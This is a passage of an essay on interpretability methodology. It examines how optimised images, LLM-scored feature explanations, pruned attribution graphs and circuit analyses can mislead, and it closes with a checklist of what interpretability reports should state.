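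Through the first two thirds of the layers, the optimised images scored close to 0. An optimised "cat" image was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of an aeroplane would be. The similarity rose only in the last third. So the image excites the output unit by a largely different route, and it is poor evidence of how the network recognises cats in photographs. (The test covered only output units, whose classes are known, so units in hidden layers could behave differently.)

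Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on how well a unit's extremes can predict its activation for other images. Suppose the activation runs from 0 to 10. Someone who knows exactly which images produce 0 and 10 can guess 5 for every other image and never be wrong by more than 5. Without strong assumptions about the unit, no rule based on the two extremes can guarantee a smaller error. The proof concerns the worst case, but the extremes may be more informative about many trained units. Geirhos and colleagues recommend optimised images for exploring a network but not for confirming a claim about it.

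An optimised image may not resemble what the unit normally responds to. Leavitt and Morcos describe a unit that responds to random noise but whose optimised image could be a plain grey square. They warn that such images encourage people to assume that the image represents the unit, that the unit has one clearly defined job, and that the unit represents the network. They recommend showing where each example lies in the full distribution.

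Ameisen and colleagues follow a similar practice and show examples at several levels between a feature's maximum and zero. They still mislabelled features. For example, they mistook a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 for one that responds to any sum ending in 5, because a 5 tended to follow in the examples. They could check this label by plotting the feature's activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, but a concept such as refusal has too many possible inputs to list.

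### How scores change with the examples drawn

Many researchers now use language models to label features. One model reads some examples and writes an explanation, and another scores how well the explanation predicts the feature's activity on other text. A paper might then display the features whose explanations scored highest.

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested whether a feature keeps its score when someone repeats the process with a new random draw of examples. They used about 250 latents from each of two language models, and measured

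reliability = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features).

If the features' typical scores have a variance of 0.01 and redrawing the examples adds a variance of 0.03, reliability is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.03), or 0.25. Van der Ben and colleagues count reliability below 0.5 as poor. Estimated reliability can be negative when a feature's scores agree less than they would by chance.

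| Score | What the second model does | Reliability, Pythia-160M | Reliability, Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts the feature's activation on each token | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Detection | Picks out the texts that activate the feature | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Fuzzing | Judges whether marked tokens are ones that activate the feature | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Purity | Labels texts for the concept, to test whether only those texts activate the feature strongly | −0.01 | −0.08 |

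Rewording the explanations mattered much less. The simulation score's reliability under rewording was 0.86 in Pythia and 0.93 in Apertus, so most of its instability came from the choice of examples.

The lists of top features were unstable too. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten best features under one draw overlapped with the ten best under another about as much as two random lists of ten would, or less. Random lists drawn from the 250 features share 0.4 features on average. Reliability can also be low because the features barely differ in how well anyone can explain them, but a list of the best ten would mean little then too.

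This instability doesn't show in the averages. Pythia's average detection score stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across four collections of text. An average over randomly chosen features may therefore be usable even when single-feature scores aren't. The experiments used one scoring model and one layer of each network, so scores may be more or less stable in other set-ups.

### How much of the behaviour the display covers

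Even a perfectly labelled set of features may account for only a small part of what the network does. Ameisen and colleagues are unusual in reporting how much their features account for. To explain one token of a model's output, they use a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but reconstructs the outputs of the model's MLP blocks from a few active features. They then draw an attribution graph whose nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the possible outputs, and "error nodes" for the part of the MLP outputs that the transcoder doesn't reconstruct. Each edge's value is the source node's activation times its weight on the target node.

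To rank the nodes, they take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges so that those leading into any one node add up to 1. A node's influence on the output is the total strength of all the paths between them:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where *A* holds the scaled edges and *I* is the identity matrix. Suppose a feature supplies 0.1 of the output's input directly. It also supplies half the input of a second feature, which supplies 0.4 of the output's. The first feature's influence is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3.

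Pruning removes the nodes and edges with the least influence. The pruned graph typically keeps a tenth of the nodes and explains 20% less of the behaviour. The table shows the trade-off for one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym. Completeness is the share of input to the important nodes that comes from nodes still in the graph, not from error nodes or pruned ones.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
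|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

The 27 nodes in the smallest graph account for about 0.021 of completeness each. The 181 nodes added in going from 55 to 236 account for only about 0.0009 each, but together they add 0.17. A reader of the default graph doesn't see them.

The omitted features can also contribute more in total than the displayed ones. Suppose an output is a simple sum in which ten displayed features contribute 4% each and 600 omitted features contribute 0.1% each. A ranking by single ablations would correctly put the ten displayed features first, since each contributes 40 times as much as any omitted one. But the omitted features together contribute 60% of the output, and the displayed ones only 40%.

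If the total is a lead of 5 logits for the right answer, removing the ten leaves a lead of 3, and removing the 600 leaves a lead of 2. The model still answers correctly in both cases, so accuracy would not reflect either loss.

The share also depends on how the researcher counts contributions of opposite sign. Suppose 300 of the omitted features each add 0.1 unit, the other 300 each subtract 0.1, and the ten displayed features each add 4. The omitted features cancel, so the displayed ones account for 100% of the net output. By absolute size, the displayed features account for 40 units out of 100, or 40%. Ameisen and colleagues use absolute values, so contributions that cancel still count as influence.

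A coverage figure needs the same scrutiny as any other importance measure. One of the graphs scored 0.80 for completeness but only 0.61 on a stricter score, which counts only influence traced back to the prompt's tokens. Both scores are calculated from the graph, not by ablating the original model. In tests on the original model, a feature's influence predicted the effect of ablating it better than its activation did, and the influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. But predictions were much less accurate for layers far from the ablated feature.

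The graph also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it can leave out the main step. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reads "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph links the prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. It probably did so because "Sally" had followed "Aunt" before.

Readers mostly see an even simpler diagram, in which the researchers have selected and grouped nodes by hand. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't measure how much these diagrams account for, because the diagrams leave out dull but necessary parts, such as features that signal a maths problem. The default graph's 0.70 therefore doesn't apply to a diagram made from it. To measure how much the diagram accounts for, someone would have to ablate everything it leaves out.

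### Whether the features still account for behaviour on other inputs

A set of features can pass that ablation test on familiar inputs but fail it on new ones. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets, with 20 kinds of bracket and at most 10 levels of nesting. The models had to predict which bracket would close a pair opened at least 10 positions earlier.

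They then simplified the second layer's keys and queries, the vectors an attention head compares to select which earlier positions to read. They found the strongest directions on 1,000 training strings, removed the rest, and ran the model. With as few as four dimensions, it still made nearly 100% of its original predictions on arrangements of brackets seen in training. On arrangements absent from training, the full model was still almost perfect, but the simplified one often made different predictions. The strongest directions seemed to capture coarse facts, such as whether the nesting level was odd or even, and to miss finer distinctions that the full model used.

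Another simplification erred in the opposite direction. Friedman and colleagues made the head read only from its highest-scoring position instead of spreading its attention. The simplified model matched the original on every test except strings nested more deeply than those in training. It did slightly better on those, so someone who studied only the simplified model would have overestimated how well the original handled them.

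Models trained to predict the next character in Java code gave similar results. One attention head appeared to copy words from earlier in the text. When Friedman and colleagues simplified it to 16 of its 64 dimensions, the model kept 75% of its correct predictions for repeated words in Java, but as few as 61% in programming languages it hadn't seen. The gap was smaller for spaces and keywords, and more deeply nested Java showed no clear gap.

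Friedman and colleagues suggest two causes. The directions came from training data, so they may omit whatever varies only in new data. Some features may also have too little variance to be among the strongest directions, as in the principal-component plots discussed earlier, even though the model depends on them for unusual inputs. Recomputing the directions with new data included would help distinguish these causes, because it would fix only the first problem.

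Coverage can also drop sharply on an unusual prompt. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled capital letters, and almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

### Consistent circuits and specific circuits

Li and Subramani measured how far a circuit found on one example applies to other examples of the same task, and whether it is particular to that task. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of parts with the highest attribution. They did this once with attention heads and MLP blocks as the parts, and once with single neurons. The task's circuit consisted of the parts selected in at least half of the examples. They defined

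reuse = average share of an example's selected parts that belong to the task's circuit

specificity gap = accuracy lost without the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost without another task's circuit.

They measured the accuracy losses on 200 further examples per task. The results below are for their main attribution method, across six tasks and five models.

| Parts | Median reuse | Average specificity gap |
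|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Single neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

The heads and blocks were consistent across prompts of the same task, but they weren't specific to that task. Removing another task's circuit, such as the one for addition, hurt performance about as much as removing the task's own circuit. The neurons were specific, but most of the top neurons in a figure for one prompt would not recur on other prompts of the same task. Latents from a sparse autoencoder, which Li and Subramani tested in Gemma-2-2B, were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

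High reuse of blocks is limited evidence of a shared mechanism, because an MLP block contains thousands of neurons and two examples can both depend on the block while using different neurons inside it. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 parts shared by the circuits of all six tasks were MLP blocks.

The attribution method also affected which parts appeared in a circuit. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of parts they shared divided by the number that appeared in either. For heads and blocks, the overlap was 0.56 between different tasks with the same method and 0.23 between two methods on the same task, so changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did.

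### The case for showing strong features first

Even a pruned attribution graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, too many for a researcher to read in full. The strongest features are a sensible place to start because they tend to be easier to understand. Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons become more interpretable at higher activations, while small activations of a feature often mix several concepts.

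Strong features also often matter. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one clearly labeled group of features in its graph represents the 6 in 36. Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of these features' activations, and the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95, so only the last digit changed.

A display can't easily be both complete and readable. Despite their warnings, Leavitt and Morcos call intuition an indispensable first step, provided that it leads to a testable claim. A display can show that ten features had the highest attribution on certain prompts, but the claim that those features are how the model adds requires the other evidence.

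### What a report should state

1. The selection rule, when the researcher set it, and how many features it chose from. If the rule uses explanation scores, the report should also give the number of draws and how far the top features changed between them. For latents, it should say whether they recur across autoencoder seeds.
2. The measure of importance, the output it refers to, whether it keeps the sign, and the inputs it averages over.
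3. The replacement value in each ablation.
4. The controls, such as random features with similar activity, or another task's circuit.
5. The share of the behaviour that the displayed features cover, on the inputs used to choose them and on new ones.
6. The effect of removing everything else, both all at once and in parts.

For the invented model with a lead of 5 logits, the caption could read: "These are the 10 latents, out of 610 active ones, with the highest attribution to the right answer's lead on 200 prompts. We set this rule before looking at any latents. Replacing the 10 with their means lowers the lead from 5 to 3. Replacing 10 random others instead lowers it to 4.95, and replacing all 600 others lowers it to 2. On 200 prompts from another source, replacing the 10 lowers the lead by 25%, compared with 40% here."
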